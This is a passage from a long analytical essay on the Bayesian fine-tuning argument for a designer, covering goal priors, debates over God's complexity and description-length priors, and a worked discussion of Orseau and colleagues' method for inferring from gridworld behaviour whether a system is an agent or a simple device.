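| All 1,000 settings equally likely | 0.001 | 1 | 0.010 |
| The door's setting twice as likely as any other | 0.002 | 2 | 0.020 |
| Half on the door's setting, the rest spread evenly | 0.5 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Half on some other setting, the rest spread evenly | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

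An agent hypothesis therefore becomes more probable only when its goal prior gives the observed setting more probability than the prior over settings does. In the last row, the goal prior is as concentrated as in the third, but on the wrong setting, so the agent becomes less probable. No goal prior can make the agent more probable for every setting, because both distributions add up to one. If the agent is more likely than chance to choose some settings, it must be less likely to choose others.

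For the constants of nature, the goal prior has to give life a probability above 10⁻¹³⁶, if Barnes is right about chance. The philosophers John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs think any ordinary uncertainty about what God wants is enough to clear a threshold that low. Donahue calls this a mere assertion. He says that his winning a lottery would be very improbable by chance but no more probable if God existed, since there is no reason to think God wants him in particular to win.

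Much therefore depends on whether life is more like Jones or more like the door. If a designer is no more likely to want life than any equally small set of alternatives, the size of Barnes's number doesn't matter, because the likelihood with a designer is just as small. If a designer has some reason to single out life, even a weak reason may be enough to make that likelihood larger.

### Is the likelihood inscrutable?

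Manson's more radical objection is that God's mind might be so different from a human mind that nobody can judge what, if anything, he would create. The likelihood would then be inscrutable, meaning that nobody could assign it a value.

Barnes replies that this would ruin Bayesian reasoning everywhere. The posterior probability of any hypothesis depends on the likelihoods of all its rivals, so a single rival with an inscrutable likelihood would make every posterior inscrutable too. This is too strong, because a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million can add at most one in a million to the total probability of the evidence, whatever its likelihood. Such a hypothesis hardly affects a comparison between hypotheses that make the evidence reasonably probable. It matters only when all its serious rivals make the evidence extremely improbable, which is the situation the fine-tuning argument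 describes.

Even when a probability is inscrutable, the posterior can still be limited. Donahue represents inscrutability by letting the probability be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose nobody can say how probable it is that an agent at the dial would want the door open, but agents with other goals leave the dial at random, as in the original example. The Bayes factor must then be between 1 and 1,000, so finding the dial at the door's setting cannot count against an agent, and the posterior must be between 0.01 and 0.91. For the constants, the Bayes factor could be below 1, because a designer who wanted empty space might deliberately choose values that rule out life.

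Barnes's other reply uses an example from Hawthorne and Isaacs's work and Manson's own. If the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, a Christian statement of belief, almost everyone would take this as evidence for God. Someone who insisted that the probability that God would write the creed in the stars is inscrutable would look foolish, and Barnes thinks the same is true of someone who says this about life. Manson answers that doubts about one claim concerning God's mind need not extend to every such claim. Donahue agrees in general, but points out that this depends on the reason for the doubts. If the reason is that God's mind is utterly unlike a human one, it applies to the creed as well.

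Manley gives a better reason for treating the two cases differently. He notes that if a Bible reference were written in the stars, people would already have a convention about what those shapes mean. An agent that wants to tell people something has to use signs they can read, so it has relatively few ways to do it. We can know this without knowing anything else about the agent. By contrast, no convention gives a meaning to the value of the cosmological constant.

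Manley also asks for consistency. Some religious philosophers argue that suffering is no evidence against God, because humans cannot judge how probable it is that God would allow it. Manley thinks these philosophers can hardly claim to know how probable it is that God would create life. He thinks both probabilities can be used, since a rough degree of confidence is not a claim to knowledge, but anyone who uses one should be prepared to use the other.

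The creed example shows less than Barnes suggests. As Donahue says, it shows at most that the general arguments for inscrutability fail. The probability that a designer would want life could still be extremely small, and anyone who uses the argument has to give some positive reason to think otherwise.

### A reason to single out life

The reason Donahue finds most promising comes from Goff and another philosopher, Michael Rota. They argue that living, thinking beings are valuable in themselves, unlike three iron atoms. We can see a powerful reason for a designer to create such beings but no comparable reason to create the atoms, so they conclude that the probability that a designer would create life is not negligible.

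Many philosophers doubt that anything is objectively valuable. Donahue's answer is that they should not be completely certain. Suppose that the probability of there being objective values is one in a billion, and that the probability of a designer's creating life if there are such values is also one in a billion. The product is 10⁻¹⁸, which is still vastly greater than 10⁻¹³⁶. (It is also far smaller than the 7 × 10⁻⁷ from the logarithmic priors, so with those priors this answer would no longer be enough.)

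A designer might also have no interest in objective value and simply like universes with three iron atoms. Donahue admits that it is hard to say what is wrong with this objection. But he argues that if the first thousand digits of π turned up in the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, people would surely infer that an intelligence put them there, without worrying that it might not care about mathematics. He concludes that they can reason the same way about life. However, the digits of π are a good choice for any agent that wants others to notice it, whatever its tastes, because anyone who knows mathematics would recognize them. This explanation does not apply to life unless life is also meant as a message.

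Manson also objects that if God is a mind without a body, then minds don't need bodies, and a God who wanted minds would not have needed a physical universe, let alone a fine-tuned one. Donahue replies that we can take the laws connecting minds with matter as given and ask only about the constants. He compares this to a fingerprint on a murder weapon. Its exact position is equally unpredictable whether or not the defendant is guilty, so the defense cannot use that unpredictability to dismiss the fingerprint.

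The reply works only if the laws connecting minds with matter are equally probable with and without a designer. Neil Sinhababu argues that they are not. He says God could have allowed almost anything to have a mind, so that even two electrons could fall in love, and a God who wanted minds would probably have done so. If he is right, the actual laws are evidence against such a God, and leaving them out of the calculation hides this. Donahue thinks the claim is unsupported because nobody can tell whether a world full of thinking electrons would be better. This objection is fair, but Manson has the same kind of doubt about life.

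A goal can also fail to explain other features of the evidence. The physicist Sean Carroll notes that the early universe was far more orderly than life required, and a designer who only wanted life would have had no reason to arrange this. Barnes replies that there is no reason to expect the extra order without a designer either, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This is correct if the designer has no preference among the universes that permit life. Barnes also suggests that God may have wanted a beautiful night sky, but a designer who wants both life and a beautiful sky is less probable than one who wants life.

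### The dart and the hidden target

In 2012 the philosopher John Roberts proposed a version of the argument that needs fewer probabilities. Someone sees a dart sticking in a blank wall and can't tell from its position whether the thrower aimed it or threw it carelessly. Then the observer puts on infrared goggles and sees a target painted on the wall, with the dart in the bull's-eye. This is strong evidence that the thrower aimed. The observer already knew where the dart was, and the goggles only revealed that it was a place worth aiming at. In the same way, people have always known that there is life, and physicists discovered that the constants lie in a narrow range that life depends on.

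Let X be the actual outcome and A the claim that X is worth aiming at. D is the claim that an agent selected X, and C the claim that a process without goals did. Roberts makes two assumptions:

- P(D | A) is much greater than P(D), because an agent is much more likely to select something if it is worth aiming at.
- P(C | A) is about the same as P(C), because a process without goals takes no notice of this.

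Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(A \mid C)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)\,/\,P(D)}{P(C \mid A)\,/\,P(C)}$$

The first assumption makes the numerator of the fraction on the right much greater than one, and the second makes the denominator about one. So the discovery that X is worth aiming at favors an agent. We don't need to assign a probability to each of the other points on the wall, so we avoid the problem with infinite ranges.

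But this only establishes which hypothesis gains. How much it gains also depends on how much of the wall the target covers. Suppose that a thrower who aims hits the target half the time and otherwise hits the wall at random. If the target covers a thousandth of the wall, a hit has a Bayes factor of about 500 in favor of aiming. If it covers half the wall, the factor is 1.5.

Roberts's first assumption is also too weak. He assumes only that the agent can draw distinctions people find intelligible, but his example depends on people liking to hit targets and on the thrower being able to see this one. Suppose the goggles instead revealed 1,000 different small drawings covering the whole wall. The dart would land on a drawing wherever it hit, so this would be no evidence of aiming unless the observer had some idea which drawings the thrower preferred. For the constants, life has to be a target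 in a way that precisely 10⁸⁰ neutrons is not, so Roberts still needs a goal prior that favors life.

### Uncertainty about the right prior

Even a designer who certainly wanted life might not have chosen laws that require fine-tuning, which permit life for only a tiny fraction of the possible constants, over laws that permit it for many. Manley imagines someone who learns that their parents conceived them while using a kind of birth control that a fertility drug would completely cancel. Given the birth control, the pregnancy is much more probable if the parents took the drug. But hardly anyone uses both at once, so the discovery may well be evidence that they didn't take it. Similarly, a designer who wanted life might be unlikely to choose laws that nearly rule it out.

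*Splitting the (In)Difference*, by Dorst and Dorst, offers an opposite comparison. A novelist who wants a hero to overcome a challenge need not make it easy, since the novelist decides how the story ends. The paper discusses a dispute between the philosophers Jonathan Weisberg and Roger White about which comparison is right.

Suppose there are only two possible sets of laws, each with a million settings of the constants. Half the settings of the lax laws permit life, but only one setting of the stringent laws does. Without a designer, every setting of either set is equally probable, so the probability of the stringent laws, given that there is life, is 1 in 500,001. On Weisberg's view, a designer who wants life is equally likely to choose any of the 500,001 combinations that permit it. The probability of the stringent laws is then the same as without a designer, so discovering them is no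 evidence of one. On White's view, such a designer is equally likely to choose either set of laws and then adjusts the constants. The probability of the stringent laws is then one half, and discovering them favors a designer by a Bayes factor of about 250,000.

Dorst and Dorst don't think anyone can be sure which of these an ideally rational person would believe. They recommend averaging the two, weighted by how plausible each seems. If White's view gets only 1 percent of the weight, the probability of the stringent laws given a designer is still about 0.005, and the Bayes factor is about 2,500. For the actual universe, they use an estimate that one in 10⁵³ settings permits life. Stringent laws are then evidence for a designer if White's view gets a weight above 2 in 10⁵³, roughly the probability of tossing 175 heads in a row.

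Critics object that believers would also have treated lax laws as evidence of a designer. According to Dorst and Dorst, this objection confuses two questions. Before we take into account that life exists, lax laws are evidence for a designer who wants life, because they make life more common. Given that life exists, they are evidence against such a designer.

The argument does not help with Sober's original objection, because Dorst and Dorst assume a designer who is certain to make life. Readers who doubt that God would want to make life may take "designer" to mean a God who does want to. The hypothesis that such a God exists has a lower prior than the hypothesis that God exists, and the argument does not help us work out how much lower.

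It also averages over rival views about what a designer would do, but treats the distribution without a designer as practically settled, on the grounds that blind chance should favor no setting over another. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that some unknown process without goals always brings the constants to a life-permitting setting, whichever laws hold. In the example with two sets of laws, the probability of the stringent laws, given life and no designer, then rises from about 0.000002 to 0.019. If White's view gets 1 percent of the weight, the probability of the stringent laws given life and a designer is only 0.005, so discovering stringent laws now counts against a designer. The discovery favors a designer again only if White's view gets more than about 4 percent of the weight.

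## Is an agent too complex to be a probable explanation?

A designer who wanted life would make a life-permitting universe probable, but only if there is a designer. The biologist Richard Dawkins thinks this is so improbable that a designer explains nothing. His argument, in the 2006 book *The God Delusion*, turns around a comparison by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who had said that life was about as likely to arise by chance as a hurricane in a junkyard was to assemble a Boeing 747. Dawkins calls God the "Ultimate Boeing 747". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

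- A designer is at least as complex as anything it designs.
- Complex things are improbable unless something simpler explains how they arose.
- A designer without such an explanation is therefore at least as improbable as its design.

Animals are complex too, but natural selection explains how they developed from simpler ones in small steps. Dawkins sees no comparable explanation for God.

*Who designed the designer* criticizes Dawkins for being vague about why God would be complex, and *An Improbable God Between Simplicity and Complexity* also raises the question of what justifies claims about the designer's complexity. One difficulty is that people in this dispute measure complexity in three different ways.

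### Parts, descriptions and histories

One measure of complexity is the number of parts. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses it in *The Dawkins Confusion*, where he replies that God is a spirit and has no parts. In an earlier book, Dawkins had called a thing complex if its parts are "arranged in a way that is unlikely to have arisen by chance alone". Plantinga points out that nothing without parts can be complex by that definition.

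Dawkins has since adopted description length as a measure of complexity. Why Evolution Is True's *Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (2023) quotes his comparison of a centipede with a lobster. Both are rows of segments, but most of the centipede's are alike, so one can describe a single segment and add "repeat". Most of the lobster's segments are different, so a book on its anatomy would be longer. A heap of junk also has many different parts, but it remains a heap of junk however they are arranged.

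The third measure is improbability given a history, which is how unlikely a particular process is to produce the thing. A lobster is extremely improbable if atoms come together at random, but much less improbable after natural selection has worked on simpler animals for hundreds of millions of years.

A program a few hundred characters long can print the first billion digits of π. The program is a short description of the printout, even though the printout has a billion parts. How probable the printout is depends on how it was produced. Someone picking digits at random would have one chance in 10 to the power of one billion of producing it, while a computer running the program is certain to.

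### Testing the premises

If complexity is the number of parts, the program is a counterexample to the premise that a designer is at least as complex as its design, because the program has a few hundred characters and its output has a billion.

If complexity is description length, a designer that follows fixed rules and takes in nothing from outside can't be much simpler than its product. A complete description of the designer also describes the product, because one could run the designer forward to produce it. The product's description can be longer only by the few bits needed to say which part of the output to look at. A designer who uses chance is an exception. Someone who tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results will almost certainly produce a string that takes about a million bits to describe.

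The premise is roughly true for description length, but it only sets a minimum, which is low if the product has a short description. Dawkins argues that God would have to know a great deal of physics and mathematics, and also read the thoughts of seven billion people at once. But knowledge that follows from a short rule adds almost nothing to a description. For example, a short program can list every theorem that follows from a given set of axioms, although the list never ends. People's thoughts would add as little to a description only if they followed from simple laws and a simple starting state, and nothing happened by chance.

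The third measure gives a different result again. A beaver is far more intricate than its dam, yet in a country where beavers have evolved, it is not surprising to find a beaver, while it would be surprising to find a dam without one. In a similar example from Plantinga, explorers on a distant planet find machines that look and work just like tractors, and their leader concludes that intelligent beings built them. A student objects that the builders would have to be at least as complex as the tractors. Plantinga thinks this objection is silly because the explorers want to explain the tractors, not organized complexity in general. Dawkins has accepted inferences of this kind in debate, but he answers that evolution can explain the builders of tractors and nothing similar can explain God.

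That answer relies on the other premise, that complex things are improbable unless something simpler explains them. If "complex" means having many parts, the premise is false. A star has vastly more particles than a watch, but gravity makes stars out of gas all over the universe. If it means having a long description, the premise is true for anyone who adopts a prior that penalizes long descriptions. If it means being improbable given a history, the premise is true by definition, but the measure can't be applied to something that has no history. Plantinga says that a being who knows everything might be an improbable arrangement of particles if particles were all there is, but that Dawkins cannot assume they are when arguing against God. Plantinga is right, but his reply does not make God probable either, because it implies only that this measure does not apply to God.

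| Measure of complexity | A designer is at least as complex as its design | Complex things are improbable unless explained |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | False: a short program prints a billion digits | False: stars have many particles and are common |
| Description length | Roughly true, if the designer uses fixed rules and no outside information | True if description length determines the prior |
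| Improbability given a history | False: beavers are less surprising than dams without beavers | True, but gives no figure where there is no history |

Only description length makes both premises true, so it gives Dawkins his best argument. Even then, his conclusion is only about the prior. A hypothesis with a low prior can still end up more probable than its rivals if they make the evidence improbable enough, and Dawkins does not calculate whether they do. Wielenberg (2009), in *Dawkins's Gambit, Hume's Aroma, and God's Simplicity*, also objects that Dawkins attacks a version of God that few traditional monotheists believe in, and recommends David Hume's criticism in the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* instead.

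### Is an unlimited agent the simplest kind?

In *The intrinsic probability of theism*, Miller (2018) describes the plausibility of theism apart from the evidence as one of the most important and least discussed parts of the case for or against it. The philosopher Richard Swinburne is a major exception to this neglect. In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, he argues that God is the simplest possible explanation (Swinburne, 2010).

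He says that simplicity and scope determine a hypothesis's prior, where scope is how much the hypothesis claims about the world. Rival explanations of the whole universe have about the same scope, so simplicity decides between them. A simple hypothesis involves few things, few kinds of things, few properties and simple mathematical relations. Suppose a library contains three pages of a connected philosophical argument, all in similar handwriting. One person may have written them, or three people with similar handwriting may have thought of the same argument, with a different page surviving from each person's text. Both hypotheses predict the same three pages, but the simpler one, with a single author, is obviously more probable.

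An explanation that appeals to an agent requires a person with powers, beliefs and purposes. Swinburne holds that the simplest such explanation has one person with unlimited power and knowledge, because any limit would also need to be stated and explained.

Swinburne's dispute with Dawkins about electrons shows how differently they count. Swinburne thinks it would be too great a coincidence for billions of electrons to have exactly the same properties with no common explanation, so he proposes that God keeps them alike. Dawkins finds it simpler for them to be alike, as with the centipede's segments, and thinks a God who controls every one of them would be far from simple. Both are partly right. As with Bernoulli's planets, the agreement would be an enormous coincidence if each electron got its properties independently, but not if a single law covers them all, and that law needs to be described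 only once.

Swinburne thinks a law cannot be what makes electrons alike, because he regards a law of nature as a summary of what individual things have the power to do. Someone who thinks that laws govern things has much less need of God to explain why electrons are alike.

Description length gives some support to Swinburne's preference for unlimited agents, because "it can do anything" is shorter than "it can do anything except" followed by a list. Defenders of his view add that physicists believe all electrons have the same mass, although they have measured very few. The hypothesis that one electron somewhere has a different mass fits the measurements almost as well. Physicists must therefore give universal claims a much higher prior than claims with exceptions.

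However, the description of a limited agent need not include a long list of exceptions. "It can lift up to 100 kilograms" takes only a few bits more than "it can lift anything", so removing the limit makes the description only slightly shorter. Some unlimited abilities also have no short description. If a description has to be a program, an agent that could answer every mathematical question correctly has no description, because no program can do that. The phrase "knows everything" is short because it names the ability without specifying how to produce it.

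### A prior without simplicity

According to Wilson (2018), in *Fundamentality and the prior probability of theism*, the philosopher Paul Draper instead holds that a theory's intrinsic probability, meaning its probability apart from any evidence, depends on its modesty and coherence. A modest theory says little, so it has few ways to be false. The parts of a coherent theory support one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to God. It starts with two hypotheses. Source physicalism is the view that the physical world came first and caused the mental world to exist, and source idealism is the reverse view. They are equally specific and seem equally coherent, so neither has an obvious advantage before the evidence is considered.

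Theism is a very specific version of source idealism. It adds that there was a single mind, and that this mind was all-powerful, all-knowing, eternal and morally perfect. If any of these claims is false, theism is false, so it must be much less probable than source idealism. If source idealism and source physicalism are equally probable, theism is also much less probable than source physicalism.

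Wilson objects to Draper's claim that source idealism and source physicalism are equally probable, arguing that considerations about what is fundamental mean Draper needs to do more to defend it. But the probabilities don't have to be exactly equal. If source idealism were ten times as probable as source physicalism, theism would still be at a disadvantage as long as its additional claims lowered its probability by more than a factor of ten.

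In many versions of theism, God exists necessarily, meaning that God could not have failed to exist. On the Internet Infidels website, Plantinga argues against Draper that the existence of such a God has an intrinsic probability of 1, which would make both modesty and complexity irrelevant. His argument confuses what is necessary with what someone has reason to be sure of. The trillionth digit of π is necessarily whatever it is, but someone who has not looked it up should give a probability of about 1/10 to its being a 7. Similarly, someone can doubt whether a necessary God exists.

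Draper's argument is more careful than Dawkins's because it does not depend on God having parts or a history, but Draper gives no figure for theism's disadvantage. Suppose each of the five additional claims has a probability of one in a thousand, given the ones before it. Together they would make theism 10¹⁵ times less probable than source idealism. That factor is large by ordinary standards but tiny compared with 10¹³⁶.

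The encyclopedia's argument therefore also depends on the rest of the evidence canceling out whatever support theism gets from fine-tuning. According to the encyclopedia, people who argue for God tend to mention a general fact and leave out the more specific ones. For instance, if God wanted intelligent life and arranged the constants to allow it, it is surprising that the universe isn't teeming with it. This is a good point, but if fine-tuning favored God by a factor of anything like 10¹³⁶, the other facts would need to be almost equally strong in the opposite direction. A few surprises about how much life there is could easily cancel out a factor of a million, but not one that large.

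### One agent or any agent

Dawkins usually argues about one particular agent. But "some agent exists" is true if any of many possible agents exists, so its probability is the sum of theirs, provided that no two of them can exist together. Suppose there are 1,000 types of agent, each with a description of 20 bits and a prior of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The probability that there is an agent of some type is

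$$1{,}000 \times 2^{-20} \approx 2^{-10}$$

or about one in a thousand. Considering the agents one at a time would make it look a thousand times smaller.

This also weakens the inference that Swinburne's simplest agent is the most probable kind of agent. Suppose a single unlimited agent has a 12-bit description, and the 1,000 types with 20-bit descriptions are all limited in different ways. The unlimited agent is 256 times as probable as any one of these types, but the limited types together are about four times as probable as the unlimited agent.

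The larger total helps to explain an observation only if many of the types would have produced it. If all 1,000 would make a universe with life, the probability that there is an agent and that it makes life is 2⁻¹⁰. If only one of them would, the probability is 2⁻²⁰, and the other 999 are as irrelevant as the other ticket holders in Manley's lottery.

### How many bits can an agent cost?

Bits make it possible to compare the complexity of an agent directly with the improbability of the constants. Let D be the number of bits by which the shortest description of the agent hypothesis exceeds that of the hypothesis without an agent. Any laws of physics that appear in both descriptions cancel out. With a description-length prior, the prior odds for the agent are 2⁻ᴰ. If q is the probability that the agent would make a life-permitting universe, and c is the probability of one without an agent,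 the two hypotheses are equally probable after the evidence when

$$D = \log_2 \frac{q}{c}$$

Barnes's figure for c was 10⁻¹³⁶. Since log₂ 10 is about 3.32, an agent that is certain to make life can have up to about 452 extra bits of description (136 × 3.32) and still be as probable as its rival. With one more bit, it is half as probable. The table shows how this limit depends on the assumptions from earlier sections. The last column uses Barnes's example of an agent with a trillion equally plausible reasons, only one of which leads to life.

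| Probability of life without an agent | Extra bits if the agent is certain to make life | Extra bits if the chance is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹³⁶ (Barnes's estimate) | 452 | 412 |
| 10⁻¹²³ (without the three pure numbers) | 409 | 369 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁷ (logarithmic priors) | 20 | −19 |
| 0.01 (a 1 percent chance of an unknown mechanism that ensures life) | 7 | −33 |

A negative number means that the agent hypothesis would need a shorter description than its rival to be equally probable. Uncertainty about the goal lowers the number by 40 bits in every row, which makes little difference at the top of the table but determines the result at the bottom.

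The figure of 452 bits also depends on judging the agent and the constants by different standards. The agent is less probable the longer its description, but the constants have Barnes's flat distributions, which make very small values extremely improbable. Someone who applies description length to agents should apply it to constants as well. Writing 10⁻³³ takes hardly more symbols than writing 10⁻³, and zero is one of the shortest numbers to write. A description-length prior would therefore behave more like the logarithmic priors, and the limit would be nearer to 20 bits than to 452.

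Whether an agent fits within either limit depends on the language of the description. The phrase "an agent that can set the constants and wants life" has 50 characters, or 400 bits at eight bits each. That is within the limit of 452, but English readers already know what an agent is, what wanting is and what counts as life. A computer supplied only with descriptions of particles and forces would need a program that produces all of these. The only detailed recipe biologists have for an intelligent agent is the human genome, which has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits each. There are certainly shorter ways to specify an agent, but nobody knows the length of the shortest description of an agent that could work out which constants permit life.

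The invariance theorem does not settle this, because its additive constant is the length of a program that translates one computer's language into the other's. A translator between two everyday programming languages is usually far longer than 452 bits, so the theorem allows an agent to be well inside the limit on one computer and well outside it on another. A change of only two bits was enough to reverse the result for the dial in the first section. Reversing it for the constants would take a larger change, but the theory does not rule that out.

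Swinburne answers a different form of the same problem, using the invented word "grue", which means green before the year 2050 and blue afterward. "All emeralds are grue" fits everything people have seen and is just as short as "all emeralds are green". He prefers "green" because people can recognize it directly, while they can understand "grue" only through a color and a date. If his rule is right, the best language is one whose basic words refer to things people experience. Those would presumably include wanting something and acting on it, so an agent would take few words to describe. Dawkins instead counts the machinery an agent would need to do what it does. Much of their dispute comes from this choice of language, and neither has an argument that would force the other to change it.

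### Purpose without an agent

If agents are improbable because minds are complex, one could instead propose a purpose without a mind. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggests that some laws of nature may be teleological, meaning that they direct the universe toward certain results, such as life and consciousness, without anyone having chosen them. John Leslie defends axiarchism, the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should. He thinks an ethical need for something can be enough to bring it into existence.

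An explanation by teleological laws doesn't have to assume a mind, but it still has to assume a goal. Goff points out that such laws could have been directed at anything. A teleological law therefore needs something like a prior over goals that favors life, just as a designer does.

A law that aims at life may not be much shorter to describe than an agent that wants it. A program that selects life-permitting constants has to find them, perhaps by trying one setting after another and checking whether life develops. That program could describe either the agent or the law. On the predictive reading of "there is an agent", it is hard to see a difference between the two. On the existence reading they are different claims, but we could not tell from their description lengths which is more probable.

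Axiarchism has a better answer to the question about goals, because it explains what exists by its goodness, and life is plausibly good. But nobody has explained how a thing's goodness could produce it. Critics argue that goodness is abstract, like a number, and that abstract things don't cause anything. Some defenders, such as the philosopher Tim Mulgan, compare goodness with logic, which restricts what can exist without causing anything. But logic rules out only contradictions, so it allows there to be nothing at all, which axiarchism has to rule out too. Leslie replies that asking for a further mechanism is a mistake, like asking what makes pain worse than pleasure.

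God acting for a good reason is at least a familiar kind of explanation, since people act for reasons every day. Whether this familiarity makes God more probable is the same question as whether "agent" should be a basic word. The fine-tuning of the constants can't help us choose between a designer and an ethical requirement if both make life certain, because it multiplies the odds of each against chance by the same factor and leaves the odds between them unchanged.

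### Agents that people have counted

This difficulty does not arise for the person who might have set the dial. People already know that the world contains about eight billion humans, so they don't have to describe a human from scratch when they reason about who was in a room. If they did, the six billion bits of the genome would make the prior negligible. Picking out a particular human from the known population takes only about 33 bits. Saying that it was someone who lives nearby takes fewer, and saying only that it was somebody takes fewer still. A count of visits to the room gives that last probability directly.

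A count of this kind replaces the complexity penalty. It also explains why the beaver and the archaeologist's toolmaker are good explanations even though both are far more complex than what they made. The explorers with the tractors have slightly weaker evidence because they have never met anyone from that planet. Still, they know of one planet where evolution produced tractor builders and none where tractors appeared without builders.

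We have not observed any agents choosing constants of nature, so we cannot base a prior for them on how often they occur. The closest substitute comes from the hypothesis that the universe is a computer simulation, which the philosopher David Chalmers takes seriously. People already build simulated worlds and will probably build much better ones, so the prior for a programmer need not depend on description length alone. But this evidence comes from a world whose constants already permit life. If the programmers live in a similar world, its constants are as fine-tuned as ours, and the hypothesis does not explain that fine-tuning. If they live in a world with quite different physics, human technology is very weak evidence of how common they are or what they would want to simulate.

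## How can behaviour show whether a system is an agent?

Animals, robots and programs keep acting, unlike a designer of the constants, so an observer can compare a long record of their behaviour with what an agent would have done. Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. It uses the predictive reading of "there is an agent", and its only data are the system's inputs and outputs.

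### Two averages and Bayes' rule

The observer starts with two collections of hypotheses. One contains devices, which are rules that give the probability of each output directly from earlier inputs and outputs. The other contains agents, each with a goal and a policy. The goal is written as a function that assigns a reward to every situation, and the policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. The observer works out which actions would best serve the goal and assumes that the agent usually takes one of them.

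Let x be the inputs and y the outputs. The marginal likelihoods of the two collections are

$$M_{\text{device}} = \sum_d w_d\, P(y \mid x, d), \qquad M_{\text{agent}} = \sum_u w_u\, P(y \mid x, u)$$

where w_d is the prior weight of device d and w_u is the prior weight of goal u. The weights w_u are the goal prior. Orseau and colleagues give each collection a prior of 1/2, so Bayes' rule becomes

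$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}}$$

Real agents make mistakes, so the method assumes that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random. Nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, and the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. With four possible actions, the result for a record of T steps is

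$$P(y \mid x, u) = \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^{+}}^{-1} \prod_{\text{best steps}} \frac{1}{b_k} \prod_{\text{other steps}} \frac{1}{4-b_k}$$

Here T⁺ is the number of steps on which the system took a best action, and b_k is the number of equally good best actions at step k.

The experiments take place in a small grid with walls, where a yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right. There are four balloons, and reaching each one is a possible goal with a prior of 1/4. Reaching the goal balloon sooner is better, so the best moves follow a shortest route to it.

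The devices know much less about the grid. They register only what is directly in front of the triangle (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and which way it last moved. That makes 24 contexts, and a device has a favorite move in each. For a context that comes up n times, in which the triangle makes each of the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, the likelihood is

$$\frac{3!\; n_1!\, n_2!\, n_3!\, n_4!}{(n+3)!}$$

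and the likelihood of the whole path is the product over all contexts. The formula is easier to follow one step at a time. Every move has probability 1/4 when a context first comes up. If the triangle makes the same move each time that context returns, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

### Six paths through the grid

Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log likelihoods, which are natural logarithms of probabilities with the sign reversed. A lower number means a better prediction, and each additional unit means the path is about 2.7 times less probable.

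| Path | Device | Agent | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 for an agent |
| A roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 for an agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion for a device |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 7 × 10¹⁴ for an agent |
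| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 for a device |

The last column follows from the two before it. For circling and wall-following, the posteriors that Orseau and colleagues print do not match their likelihoods. The likelihoods differ by 19.47 for circling and 25.46 for wall-following, but the printed posteriors imply differences of 19.40 and 17.24. Both sets of figures strongly favour a device over an agent.

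An experimenter can choose the triangle's moves, so a person with a purpose may be behind even the circles. "Device" means only that a simple reaction predicts the path better than any of the four balloons does. For the wall-following path, Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but a rule for turning at walls does the job without a goal. (Such a rule belongs to Dennett's design stance, which they say they leave out.)

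The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, so at least 15 of the steps were mistakes. An agent is still a better explanation of the route than a device that responds only to what is in front of it, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and such a device would rarely get there.

For random moves, the posterior probability of a device is 0.92, but both collections predict the path worse than a fair four-sided die, which would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6. The posterior is high because the device description predicts the path slightly less badly than the alternative, and the calculation considers only those two possibilities.

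For the path that changes balloons, an agent that must keep one goal throughout scores 92.14, and a device wins by a huge margin. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent switch goals, with probability 1/(t+1) at step t, which improves its score to 30.30. The change is sensible because people often change their minds halfway, and it worsens the score of an agent that never switches by at most ln(t+1), or about 4.6 after 100 steps. The path is the same in both calculations, so the result reverses entirely because of the prior over agents.

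The results also depend on the equal priors for agents and devices. The direct route to the magenta balloon looks like an obvious case of an agent, but its Bayes factor is only 940, so with a prior of 1/1,000 for an agent, the posterior would be slightly below one half.

### Ten steps down a corridor

A small example shows where these numbers come from. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps right down a long corridor toward the red balloon, and each step is the single best move for reaching it. The other balloons are in the opposite direction, so an agent that wanted one of them would almost never take this path.

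For an agent that wants the red balloon, the first step has probability 1/2, because all error rates are equally likely. The second has probability 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. Their product is 1/11. Multiplying this by the goal's prior of 1/4 gives 1/44 for agents as a whole.

A device is in the same context at every step, with an empty cell ahead and a last move to the right. Its likelihood is

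$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{3}{6} \times \cdots \times \frac{10}{13} = \frac{1}{286}$$

The Bayes factor for an agent is 6.5, and the posterior is 0.87.

Suppose the corridor is a staircase in which the triangle has to alternate between moving right and moving up. There are two contexts, a wall ahead after a move to the right and a wall ahead after a move up, and each occurs five times. The device has to learn a separate move for each context, so it gets 1/56 for each, or 1/3,136 altogether. The agent still gets 1/44, because its goal already determines the correct move at every corner and it only has to learn one error rate.

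With 1,000 equally likely goals instead of four, however, the agent's likelihood falls to 1/11,000, and it loses in both corridors.

| What the device reacts to | Device's likelihood | Posterior for an agent with 4 goals | Posterior for an agent with 1,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor, one context | 1/286 | 0.87 | 0.025 |
| Staircase, two contexts | 1/3,136 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Either corridor, if the device reacts only to its exact position | 1/1,048,576 | 0.99996 | 0.99 |

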